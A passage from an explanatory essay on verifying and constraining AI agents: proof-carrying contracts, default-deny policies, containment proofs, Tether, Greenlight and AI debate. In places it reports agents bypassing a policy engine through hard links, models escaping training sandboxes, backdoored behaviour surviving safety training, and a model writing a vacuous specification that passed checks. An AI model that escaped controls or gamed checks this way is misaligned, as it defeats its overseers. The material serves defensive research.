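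4. If the proof passes, the Airlock carries out the call and returns the result. If it fails, nothing happens, and the agent receives the reason as an error message. The agent can then repair the proof, change the call or try something else.

The statement in step 2, which Ciliberto and colleagues call the obligation, has a simple form. Write C(s) for "state s satisfies the contract". Write D(i, s, s′) for "the tool's model allows state s′ at some point during a call with input i that starts in state s". An agent that sees v must then prove:

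For every active state s where View(s) = v and C(s) holds, some s′ satisfies D(i, s, s′), and every s′ that satisfies D(i, s, s′) also satisfies C(s′).

The statement covers every state that would look the same to the agent, so the agent cannot rely on guesses about facts hidden from it. It also covers everything that might happen during the call, including a payment that stalls halfway. The statement requires that some s′ exists because, if the model contained no outcomes for a call, it would be trivially true that every outcome in the model satisfies the contract, and the Airlock would approve the call without any information about its effects.

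Proofs take time to find, and the world may change in the meantime. While the agent works, the Airlock repeatedly runs a control routine, which can, for example, end the contract and refund the client as a deadline approaches. Each proof must still hold after a stated number of these control steps. If more steps than that have passed, the proof expires.

A policy engine like the one that forbade routing changes during a deployment needs rules it can evaluate immediately, and whoever writes them must foresee every situation in which a permitted action does harm. Ciliberto and colleagues compare this with driving. A crash is easy to recognise, but nobody can easily list all the situations in which braking or steering causes one. Under a proof-carrying contract, the parties prohibit crashes, and the agent has to show that its proposed manoeuvre will not cause one.

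The same approach deals with the city's invoices. A limit on transfers between departments applies to an internal invoice as long as the model of the payment software records the payment as a transfer. If the model records it as an ordinary purchase, the limit won't apply, and the gap reappears in the model.

### A trip for 2,000 euros

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees, and may send the passport only to the consulate. It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 from an AI model that both parties chose in advance. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's 300-euro fee, and it refunds the fee to the family if the visa office refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

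The agency earns a commission from one hotel, the Belvedere, so its agent tries that one first.

| The agent's request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Book the Belvedere for 260 euros | Refused: the hotel has no recorded rating |
| Rate the Belvedere | Allowed: the rating is 5 |
| Rate the Belvedere again | Allowed: the recorded rating stays at 5 |
| Rate the Hotel Aurora | Allowed: the rating is 8 |
| Book the Aurora for 900 euros | Allowed: total commitments are now 900 euros |
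| Send the passport to an address given in an email | Refused: the recipient is not the consulate |
| Claim the fee while the visa is pending | Refused: the task is not complete |
| Claim the fee after the consulate grants the visa | Allowed: the agency receives 300 euros |

The proof for the Aurora is mostly arithmetic. The agent has spent nothing, and the amount in the booking request caps all charges, so commitments can reach at most 900 euros during the call. That is below 2,000, the recorded rating of 8 is above 7, and the booking does not involve the passport. For the Belvedere, the statement to prove is false because no qualifying rating is on record. This check works without the Airlock detecting the commission or recognising the email as an attack.

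The first refusal gave the family no information about the Belvedere's quality. If the hotel had later received a 9, the agent could have booked it, and the refusal would have added one step.

A trip can also go wrong without breaking the contract. Suppose the agent books the Aurora for a second night at the same price. Commitments reach 1,800 euros, which is within the limit, but only 200 euros remain for the third night. If no hotel with a rating of 7 is available for that amount, the agency never earns its fee, which gives it a reason to plan better, but the family still has two nights it may not be able to use. Ciliberto and colleagues give a similar example, in which a contract requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates.

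The session is an illustration, and the paper reports no trial with working agents. Its authors checked their theorems in Lean and published the code. They propose that a future evaluation measure whether contracts capture what people intend, whether agents find proofs in time, and how the arrangement's overhead compares with that of other safeguards. It should also count refused calls, so that a system that refuses everything does not look like a success. Until someone runs such a trial, nobody knows how many harmless actions agents would abandon because they could not find a proof.

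### What the guarantee assumes

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds at every moment from its start to its close, whatever the agent tries. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's intentions or abilities, but it does make assumptions about the rest of the system:

- The checker accepts only valid proofs.
- Each tool's model includes every state that the real tool can bring about.
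- The contract starts in a state that satisfies it, and the Airlock's control routine never breaks it.
- The Airlock runs as its designers specified.

These assumptions guarantee only that the Airlock's records satisfy the contract. To protect the actual money and passport, the records must also stay accurate, and the contract's clauses must rule out what the parties want to prevent. For example, if the Aurora charges a cleaning fee of 60 euros that its booking service does not report, the family pays 960 euros while the records show 900, even though every proof was valid. The agent must also be able to act only through the Airlock. If it had its own internet connection, it could cancel a booking without proving anything.

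Ciliberto and colleagues use "coverage" for the assumption about tool models, which is unrelated to the coverage of a reviewer's criteria. A model of the booking tool might include every state the tool can produce, while the contract still allows mismatched dates, noisy rooms and most other ways a trip can go wrong.

A tool model can also include too many possible outcomes. Suppose the booking tool's model allowed for a hotel doubling its charge. The agent would have to show that the total stays within budget even then. It could still book one night at the Aurora for 900 euros, since twice that is 1,800. But the Airlock would refuse a second night at the same price, even if the real total for both nights was only 1,800 euros. With a more cautious model, the Airlock therefore misses fewer harms but makes more false refusals.

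The parties can make someone responsible for each assumption or openly accept it as a risk. For example, the booking service could be responsible for reporting all its charges. The paper also shows how to combine guarantees about separate tools, so the parties do not have to justify every contract from scratch.

### Cryptographic certificates and checked plans

Two proposals from June 2026 divide the work differently. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) suggests that an agent attach a short cryptographic proof to each important action. A compiler first turns the policy into an algebraic expression that equals zero when the action obeys the policy and is positive when it does not. An equality between two numbers becomes the square of their difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication.

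Suppose a policy requires a payment to match an invoice and the account number to match the supplier's. The expression is (payment − invoice)² + (account − supplier's account)². If the invoice is for 900 euros, a payment of 900 euros to the right account gives 0, and a payment of 905 euros to the same account gives 25. The agent then proves that the expression equals zero. The receiver can check the proof without repeating the agent's calculation, and some versions of the method keep the agent's confidential data hidden from the receiver.

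This could suit two companies that want to check each other's agents without revealing their internal records. But it adds cryptography to the trusted base. A proof in Lean relies on rules of logic, while a cryptographic proof also relies on certain calculations being too hard for a forger. Halo2, one of the proof systems Gabbay considers suitable, uses elliptic curves, and Valsorda thought the December 2026 advisory implied a weakness in that area. The scheme is still a proposal and has not been fully implemented. Gabbay also stresses that a certificate cannot show that the policy was wise or that the compiler translated it correctly.

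Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, built and tested a system for controlling batteries and power stations in which the proposer supplies no proof. The proposer drafts several steps ahead (four in most of the battery tests), and a trusted verifier simulates them until it reaches one that would break a hard limit. A separate check estimates whether the safe steps would cost too much. The system carries out the longest run of steps that passes both checks. If the first step fails either check, a slower trusted solver chooses the next action.

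When the researchers let language models control the battery directly, a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters broke the limits in 98 per cent of runs, and a smaller one broke them in every run. When the verifier checked their proposals, neither model broke the limits, and costs were only 3.2 and 2.0 per cent higher than with the trusted solver alone. An adversary that knew exactly how the verifier worked also failed to get a violation past it, although it forced the system to fall back on the solver at every step. In the power-station tests, drafts from a model with 8 billion parameters made the system 2.96 times as fast on average as the solver alone, at 2.1 per cent extra cost.

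There were no violations because the design rules them out, provided that the verifier knows the exact limits and can predict what each action does. The tests mainly show that this safety added little cost. Zhou and colleagues also explain why a learned score should not decide what is safe. If the score can be wrong by some margin, an action that is unsafe by less than that margin may pass, and a capable proposer can search for such actions. They use a learned estimate only for cost, where a mistake wastes money but cannot break a limit.

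A battery is an unusually easy case because its equations are short enough for the verifier to do the whole calculation itself. The solver also acts in the proposer's place, which a reviewer with only a veto cannot do. The city needs no solver for its budget reform, because if the reviewer refuses, the finance official keeps approving transfers. But the city does need a way to predict the reform's effects, and four steps of simulation won't provide one.

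### Proofs that no reviewer could read

In the 1990s, the ability to find proofs was scarce. AI systems now produce more proofs than any person could read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. The proof runs to 13 million lines of Lean and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof, published in 1995, took up 129 pages, and other mathematicians needed months to verify it.

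In October 2026 an AI system from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that the refutation came with a proof in Lean. Many other results assumed the hypothesis was true, so even a very capable reviewer might well have rejected the refutation if it judged by plausibility. A proof checker tests only whether the proof is valid, so restricting the reviewer to vetoes that a checker can verify avoids this kind of false refusal.

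The method also works on ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* that the proofs total 180 million lines. Reading them at one line a second, without a break, would take more than five and a half years.

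A reviewer that cannot follow these proofs can still run the checker and act on the result. This is the strongest evidence for the proof design, because the check is no weaker when the proposer is much more capable than the reviewer. However, none of these projects involved a veto over an AI system's actions, and in each one people had already decided what Claude or OpenAI's system had to prove.

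### Why a safe action is harder to state than a theorem

A reviewer that relies on a checker still has to know what the proof establishes. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A mathematician can compare the Lean version of that line with the ordinary one without reading the other 13 million lines. A refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis must show that some algorithm solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time. That statement needs definitions of an algorithm and of running time, but these have long been standard in textbooks.

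The statements about software libraries already depend on a model of something outside mathematics. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs that call the libraries, with inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, on a modelled RISC-V processor running a modelled version of Linux. Within those bounds, each program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library could meet that standard and still return wrong answers, and other programs may use parts of it that the test programs never run.

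There is no agreed way to state the claim "This change to the city's payments is safe", even at length, but there is for parts of it. An AI system could prove condition C, that no input makes the automated step in the payment software approve a transfer above 50,000 euros. A test transfer of 50,001 euros checks only one case, whereas a proof would cover all of them. Condition B, that the budget system cannot alter the log, could be proved from the access permissions. Only part of condition A can be proved. A proof can show that the software always obeys an official who restores human approval, but whether the official notices a problem and acts within one working day depends on people, so the city still needs the drill.

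Other harms are hard to rule out by proof because they are not properties of the software, which is a separate problem from the limits on what any proof system can certify. In the earlier finance office example, the harm is that after three years nobody remembers how to assess a transfer. The city could give the proof something to refer to by measuring that skill, for example by requiring two officials to pass a yearly test on sample transfers and making automated approval depend on the recorded results. The proposer could then prove that automated approval stops whenever fewer than two officials have passed. But the proposer cannot prove, and the checker cannot check, that the test measures the skill the office would need in a crisis.

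## Hard constraints and refusal by default

A city that cannot get a proof of everything it cares about can still decide in advance what its budget system may do. It can prohibit certain actions and allow everything else, or permit certain actions and refuse everything else. These designs are easy to confuse because both look like a list of rules, but if a proposal is unforeseen and the list doesn't cover it, the first design allows it and the second refuses it.

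The city's limit of 50,000 euros on automated transfers is a prohibition, so the internal invoice for 400,000 euros got past it because an invoice does not count as a transfer. If the city instead permitted automated transfers of up to 50,000 euros and nothing else, the software would refuse to pay the invoice, even if nobody in the city had ever thought of invoices. It would also refuse to return 30 euros to a resident who had paid a parking fine twice, because nobody had thought to permit refunds.

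How well a permission protects the city depends on its wording. If the city permits the system to pay approved suppliers, and the software counts other departments as suppliers, the system will still pay out the 400,000 euros.

A hard constraint is a prohibition with no exceptions. Suppose the city has one that protects the finance official's power to restore the old procedure. Thieves then steal the official's password, and the budget system proposes suspending the official's account for an hour. The reviewer has to refuse, even though the suspension would help. The city accepts that loss because a weak reviewer can't reliably tell a good reason for an exception from a merely persuasive one.

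### Fail-safe defaults

Default-deny comes from the design of shared computers. In 1965 Edward Glaser suggested basing access on permission rather than exclusion, so that nobody can open a file until a rule allows it. By 1975 computer scientists knew this as the principle of fail-safe defaults. They reasoned that the designers of any large system will think too little about some part of it, and that it is safer for a missing rule to keep people out of that part than to let them in.

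People also notice a missing permission sooner than a missing prohibition. Residents will complain within weeks if the city forgets to permit refunds of parking fines, but if it forgets to prohibit large invoices, the payments go through and nobody has a reason to check them.

Default-deny needs support from two other principles of the same period. Complete mediation means the system checks every access, including those during start-up, maintenance and recovery from a crash. The city's payment rules achieve little if a maintenance tool can write directly to the file the bank reads. Designers should also be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because someone may have since withdrawn the permission.

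Economy of mechanism means keeping the checking program small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line. Inspection is needed because ordinary users don't attempt forbidden actions, so ordinary use won't reveal a flaw that permits them. This principle favours a short program over a language model as the reviewer, since nobody can check billions of parameters by reading them.

### What each list costs

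Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 proposals in a year, 20 of which would do harm. A list of prohibitions lets through 8 of the harmful proposals and refuses none of the harmless ones, while a list of permissions lets through only 2 harmful proposals but refuses 280 harmless ones.

| | Prohibitions, everything else allowed | Permissions, everything else refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals stopped | 12 | 18 |
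| Missed harms | 8 | 2 |
| Coverage | 60 per cent | 90 per cent |
| False refusals | 0 | 280 |

Switching from prohibitions to permissions prevents 6 more harms and adds 280 false refusals, or about 47 per harm prevented. Permissions are therefore better if an average missed harm costs more than about 47 times as much as an average false refusal. If a false refusal costs the city 500 euros in delay and staff time, the break-even point is about 23,000 euros per harm. A leak of residents' bank details, which nobody can undo, probably costs much more than that, while a payment to the wrong department, which an official can reverse the next morning, probably costs much less.

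The city can use the permission list for irreversible changes and the prohibitions for everything else. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 proposals would make irreversible changes, and 2 of those 100 are harmful. If the error rates stay the same, the city wrongly refuses 28 harmless proposals instead of 280. The prohibitions miss about 7 of the 18 harmful proposals among the other 900, but the city can reverse those. This arrangement depends on sorting the proposals correctly, and a proposer gains by presenting an irreversible change as a reversible one.

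The figures also assume that the proposals stay much the same from year to year. Suppose a more capable budget system comes up with 20 harmful schemes of a kind nobody has seen. The prohibitions cover only harms that somebody foresaw, so they might miss all 20, while the permissions would stop any scheme that did not fit a permitted category. But a more capable system will also come up with more harmless ideas that nobody has seen, so as the proposer improves, default-deny both prevents more harm and blocks more harmless proposals.

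### Proving that the software holds, whatever the AI does

Either list is useless if an AI system can get the software to ignore it. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, set out a way to prove that it can't. They work on the agent framework, the software through which an AI agent reads files, calls tools and affects the outside world, and they prove nothing about the AI itself. The method has four steps:

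1. The framework's designers fix a menu of requests that the AI can make.
2. For the proof, the researchers replace the AI with an empty procedure that may return any request on the menu at any moment. An honest assistant, a brilliant schemer and a random number generator all fit this description, since each of them only produces some sequence of requests.
3. The researchers write a simplified model of the framework and prove that the model obeys the safety policy under every possible sequence of requests.
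4. They prove that every step the framework's detailed design can take matches a step in the simplified model, and that the detailed step obeys the policy whenever the simplified one does. Applying this from the starting state onward gives the result for runs of any length.

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a minimal agent framework, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Under the policy, the agent can only read files inside one folder, call approved tools, and take up to a fixed number of steps. A request outside these permissions has no effect. Dafny checked the proof for each route through the software in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

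Under a proof-carrying contract, the agent has to find a new proof for every tool call. In this framework, one proof about the software covers every later request, so the agent never has to abandon a harmless action because it could not find a proof. However, the framework itself must be able to check whether the policy allows each request when it is made.

The method covers harms that require an agent to act on something outside itself. Moon and Varshney list unauthorised network access, irreversible payments, deletion of files, changes to databases, theft of a model's weights and tampering with monitoring. The method does not cover truthfulness, deception or manipulation, because these depend on what the AI's words mean. The city could prove that its budget system sends reports only to the council, but not that the reports are honest, and a misleading report might persuade the council to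 make the harmful payment itself.

Even for network access and payments, a narrower menu gives a stronger guarantee. If the menu includes running any command on the computer, the proof can show who may run commands but not what the commands do. PocketFlow's menu has only four kinds of request, and Moon and Varshney regard frameworks with dozens as the real engineering test. The guarantee also requires every effect to pass through the menu. A direct network connection or a bug in the operating system bypasses the proof, so Moon and Varshney recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage. Sandboxes can also fail, and they mention a Linux kernel flaw that went undiscovered for nearly a decade.

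Their experiments also exposed a subtler failure. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and the model that wrote the safety properties normally could not see the framework's code, so it could not simply describe what the code already did. For comparison, the researchers let the model see the code. When a test program did not fit the template for safety properties, the model left one of the template's fields empty. A rule about every item on an empty list is automatically true, so Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed three further quality checks even though that rule constrained nothing. A city would have the same problem if it proved that every recorded payment is below 50,000 euros, using software that never records payments.

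### Systems built on these designs

Security specialists give this kind of work high priority. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked areas of AI security by importance. They placed permission frameworks for AI agents third and formal verification of security properties ninth. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

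Amazon Web Services (AWS) released a preview of a default-deny service called Greenlight in December 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that an agent can reach no tool or network destination until a team allows it. A language model drafts more detailed rules from the company's procedures and records, and people approve them. Greenlight then uses mathematical logic to find conflicting rules and any paths to resources the agent should not reach. Before accepting a rule, the team can see which past tool calls the rule would have blocked and catch some false refusals before they hold up work. A gateway outside the agent enforces the approved rules.

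AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, argues against relying on a second AI agent as the checker. *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports his calculation that an agent with a 0.1 per cent error rate has about a 35 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly. The figure is nearer 37 per cent if errors are independent and a single one spoils the task. Fixed rules don't make random errors like these, but if a rule has a gap, a capable agent that finds it once can use it repeatedly.

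Two analysts describe such gaps in *AWS推出Greenlight* (CBINEWS, 2026), a Chinese trade press article. Frank Dickson points out that Greenlight's analysis relies on what tools report. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof does not cover that mistake. A rule written for one spelling of a value does not cover another spelling, and a proof can show that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right. Shashi Bellamkonda notes that a finance department can set a limit on refunds, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers.

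Bellamkonda also asks whether Greenlight would allow, block or escalate an action that no rule covers. Default-deny settles this only for unapproved tools, not for an unforeseen use of an approved one, such as an internal invoice sent through the ordinary payment software. Greenlight is too new to have a track record, and several of the companies Pogorelec names are still planning to use it.

There is more evidence about Tether, a policy engine that Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues presented in *Tether* (November 2026). It controls agents that type commands into a computer's terminal. The text of a command may not reveal what it will do, since a script can open a network connection that its name doesn't suggest. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable layer over the computer's files, records what the command reads and writes, and holds back its network requests. If the observed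 effects obey the policy, Tether makes the changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

Tether also tracks where sensitive information goes. In the researchers' example, an agent may upload a public status report to a website but must not send the company's inventory there. Tether allows the agent to upload the report. The agent then copies the inventory into the report file. Tether allows the copy but labels the report as sensitive, so it blocks the same upload command when the agent repeats it. A plain list of permitted commands would have treated the two uploads alike.

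The policy in the researchers' tests combines the two designs. It allows any action that no rule forbids, but for some tasks it refuses every network destination outside an approved list. The policy has 24 rules and many exemptions, which makes it hard to check by reading. Sistla and colleagues therefore used Lean to prove seven short statements about it, including that secret data never reaches the agent. A person can compare those statements with the company's intentions without tracing how the rules interact.

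On two collections of recorded agent runs, Tether stopped all 344 attacks within its scope and refused 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7 per cent). It refused some of these because a command that searched many files also opened a secret one. Tether could not detect whether the command had used the secret contents, so it treated them as used.

The 344 attacks within Tether's scope exclude runs that used databases or background programs, which Tether can block but cannot yet follow in detail. They also exclude attacks that only someone who understood the content would recognise, such as malicious code in a file the agent was allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2 per cent of runs in one collection and 22.1 per cent in the other require that kind of judgement. They refined the policy partly by trying it on benchmark runs and changing the rules that needed improvement, so the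 results show that a good policy exists for these tasks, but a company writing its first policy for new tasks should expect to do worse.

Sistla and colleagues also instructed an AI agent to bypass Tether on ten tasks. At first the agent succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts, partly because Tether did not follow hard links, which give one file several names. After the researchers fixed the gaps, none of the agent's attempts succeeded.

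OpenAI applies a much blunter rule to its own models. In October 2026 it announced that it would no longer give its most capable ("frontier") models internet access during training. The decision followed a series of incidents, according to Campbell (2026) in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, presents sandboxing during research as one layer of defence, followed by other safeguards for internal use and public release.

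Keeping the models offline is default-deny with nothing on the permitted list, so nobody has to judge which websites are safe. Complete mediation, which means checking every attempt at access, is still difficult. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new environment. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. The restriction also created extra work, because OpenAI had to build what it calls "an offline world" for the models to work in.

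OpenAI backs up the barrier with two ways to stop a model. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November statement, one automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The other halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would limit a long attack, but a model could send a small file in much less time.

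### Enforcing a constraint or training a model to respect it

Greenlight, Tether and PocketFlow's verified framework block certain effects without restricting the AI system's goals or what it attempts. Anthropic's few firm rules for Claude work differently, because they rely on training the model not to do certain things. Such constraints hold only as far as the training succeeded.

Moon and Varshney think this difference matters more as models improve. Evidence about trained behaviour comes mostly from tests, and they cite an earlier experiment in which models with planted bad behaviour kept it through standard safety training. But a proof about a framework remains valid when somebody connects a more capable model. Their argument is convincing for requests that pass through the menu. However, a more capable model may be better at getting round the menu, as the escapes in OpenAI's tests suggest,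 so the protection as a whole can still weaken.

Sistla and colleagues compared enforcing a policy with telling a model to apply it. They gave Tether's rules to Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code in which a language model reviews commands before they run. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the reviewer, Auto Mode stopped 307 of the 344 attacks and refused 55 of the 1,590 harmless runs. The model sometimes allowed connections to destinations outside the approved list, although it had been given the list, and its verdict on the same run could vary. With its default rules instead of Tether's, Auto Mode stopped 315 attacks and refused 155 harmless runs.

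Tether missed nothing on the same runs, but the comparison favours it in two ways. The researchers selected attacks that Tether can follow. Tether also monitors what a command does, while Auto Mode receives only the command and can't detect an attack hidden inside a script. So the experiment does not show how much of the difference comes from enforcement and how much from better information. Auto Mode with Tether's rules refused fewer harmless runs than Tether did.

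Training can influence conduct that an outside rule cannot describe. A developer can train a budget system not to mislead the council, and the system may then behave honestly even in situations that nobody listed. The city would have no guarantee of this, but no framework could provide one either. A trained constraint also stays with the model wherever it runs, whereas the city's payment software protects only payments that pass through it.

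An outside constraint can, however, protect people from a model whose training is unfinished. OpenAI notes that models in development may not yet have completed their safety training. Until then, a developer cannot count on a model to respect a prohibition and has to rely mainly on the surrounding software to make prohibited actions impossible.

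## Requiring proposals to be broken into small checks

Lists of permissions and prohibitions apply to single actions, such as a payment or a network connection, so they can't settle the budget reform's larger claim that the city can safely do without the finance official's approval. Decomposition requires the proposer to support such a claim with answers to small questions, such as whether the log has an entry for every payment the bank made in March, or whether the last drill restored human approval within a day. The reviewer may block the proposal only if an answer is wrong.

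Breaking a proposal into small checks works only if a system that cannot answer the large question can answer the small ones, and if those answers together settle the large one. Computer scientists have proved that both conditions hold for a wide range of mathematical questions. There is less evidence that they hold for proposals like the city's.

### What a limited judge can settle

Most of the theory concerns debate between two AI systems before a weaker judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, illustrate it by counting prime numbers. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. She has to divide her total between the lower and upper halves of the range. If she correctly gives 41,538 for the lower half, she must give 36,962 for the upper half, which is two too many. The other debater, Bob, points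 to the upper half, and Alice divides it again. After at most 20 divisions they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add two numbers at each stage and test one number at the end. Alice can move her error between the halves but can't remove it, so Bob can expose it as long as he knows which half is wrong at each stage.

Irving and colleagues show that, when two debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can settle any question in the class PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially long. With only one debater, the same judge can settle only questions whose answers have a short proof, which most researchers believe is a much smaller class. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only" because real debaters have limited computing power and real judges make mistakes.

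The judge also needs a trustworthy source for the fact that the debate narrows to. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, a simple image classifier was shown only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Letting two debaters choose the pixels raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent, but the debaters could not lie about a pixel's colour. If two systems argue about a coin toss, the judge cannot tell which is right without seeing the coin. Similarly, a dispute about the city's yearly spending might narrow to one payment, and the reviewer would then have to check it against the bank's records, because the budget system could have altered its own copy.

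*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation, and Bob points to one step that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the result of that step and the two values that went into it. For a computation of m elementary steps, this takes log₂ m + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for about a million steps and 33 for about a billion. No method can do much better in general, because the judge must read at least log₂ n bits when the answer depends on n bits of data.

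The debaters in that proof have unlimited computing power. In an earlier scheme, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the honest debater needs only a moderate amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements also stays constant however long the computation is. The scheme is intended for tasks such as drafting a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and experts cannot read every draft. During training, a person would judge only a few sentences of each contract. After training, no human judge takes part, and users accept the first debater's answer unless the second, acting as a reviewer with a veto, points out a flaw.

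The debaters must, however, be able to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the written-out argument can be far too long for any AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short. The debaters could instead expand only the part in dispute, as in the count of primes, but this depends on Bob knowing which part to dispute.

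### Flaws that neither side can find

Sometimes Bob knows that an argument is wrong but not where the error is. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020), after it arose in their experiments with debate. A dishonest debater can exploit it by dividing an easy question into hard ones.

The standard example is a claim that a large number is prime. The Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose Alice claims that the product of two very large primes is itself prime. One of its factors must lie below its square root, so she divides that range into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob has run the test and knows that one of her ten claims is false, but he would have to find the factor to say which one. If he guesses, Alice divides the interval he chose into ten more.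 Before Eric Lu published a factor of RSA-260, Alice could have used this method to defend the claim that it was prime, even though anyone could show within moments that it was not.

A budget system could produce such an argument without trying to deceive anyone. Suppose its case for a reform rests on a forecast with 5,000 assumptions about how departments spend. The reviewer can tell that the last four forecasts of this kind were badly wrong, but not which assumption is at fault this time. The proposal will go through if the reviewer may refuse only when it can name a false assumption, but letting it refuse any argument too long to search for errors would block sound forecasts as well.

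### Making the proposer find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, shift the burden of finding the flaw. Bob only has to give probabilities, and Alice has to show that they are wrong:

1. Alice breaks her claim into a few smaller claims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each of them is to be true, and how the answers depend on one another.
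3. Alice picks one of the smaller claims and states whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. Alice and Bob repeat the procedure on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

At each stage, a scoring rule compares Bob's estimate for a claim with what his estimates for its parts imply. Alice gains only if she correctly predicted the direction of the difference. At the last stage, the person's judgement replaces Bob's new estimates.

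In the example of the large number, Bob can answer that exactly one of the ten intervals contains a factor and that, as far as he can tell, each is equally likely to contain it. Each of Alice's ten claims is then 90 per cent likely to be true, although they can't all be true. Alice can't find the factor either, so she will probably pick an interval without one, where Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. An argument that would have beaten Bob under the old rules now gains her very little.

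Honest proposers can rely on winning only if their arguments are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. Suppose that 8 of 12 studies found a drug effective. At least two of the eight must be wrong for the majority to disappear, so ρ is 8 ÷ 2, or 4. If each study has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 20 per cent chance of disappearing. If an argument instead has 12 steps that must all hold, ρ is 12, and the same chance of error in each step can give the conclusion up to a 60 per cent chance of changing.

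If Alice is honest and can answer every question about a stable argument, she wins against any Bob. She loses if she can find only unstable ways to divide the argument, even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their procedure rejects these correct arguments, because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example of unstable arguments, since one false step can ruin them. The researchers suggest that debaters might prove mathematical claims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

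The guarantee against a dishonest Alice doesn't require stability, but it is too weak for a veto over dangerous actions. It holds on average over many questions, so Bob may lose on the one proposal that matters most. The bound on his effort contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of smaller claims at each stage. That factor is 512 for three claims and about 69 billion for twelve, so Alice must divide her argument into very few parts at a time. The proof also shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. The procedure that constructs it requires the true answers, so nobody can run it, and developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds an equally good strategy. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the theorem's original definition of stability.

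### How many questions to ask

A reviewer may also answer some of the small questions wrongly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for this in its analysis of a person reviewing a language model's claim. It counts a check as evidence only if the check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies. A request for clarification may guide later checks, but the model's answer to it does not count as evidence.

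One of their examples is a conference organiser who checks a schedule against requirements for rooms and speakers. Suppose there are 20 requirements and the schedule breaks one of them. Checking one requirement at random finds the problem 5 per cent of the time. Checking all 20 should find it, but if the organiser gets one check in a hundred wrong, a schedule that meets every requirement will still fail at least one check 18 per cent of the time. Adding checks therefore makes false claims less likely to pass but true claims more likely to fail.

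Some checks avoid most of this trade-off. Freivalds' test, a randomised check of a matrix multiplication, catches a wrong result at least half the time, wherever the error is. A reviewer as careful as the organiser, applying the test five times, would accept a wrong result about 3 per cent of the time and refuse a right one about 5 per cent of the time. Small checks are therefore most useful when an error anywhere in the proposal affects many of them. A false payment among 65,000 correct ones affects only one check, unless the reviewer can also compare totals.

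Splitting an argument can also make its parts harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### FormalJudge

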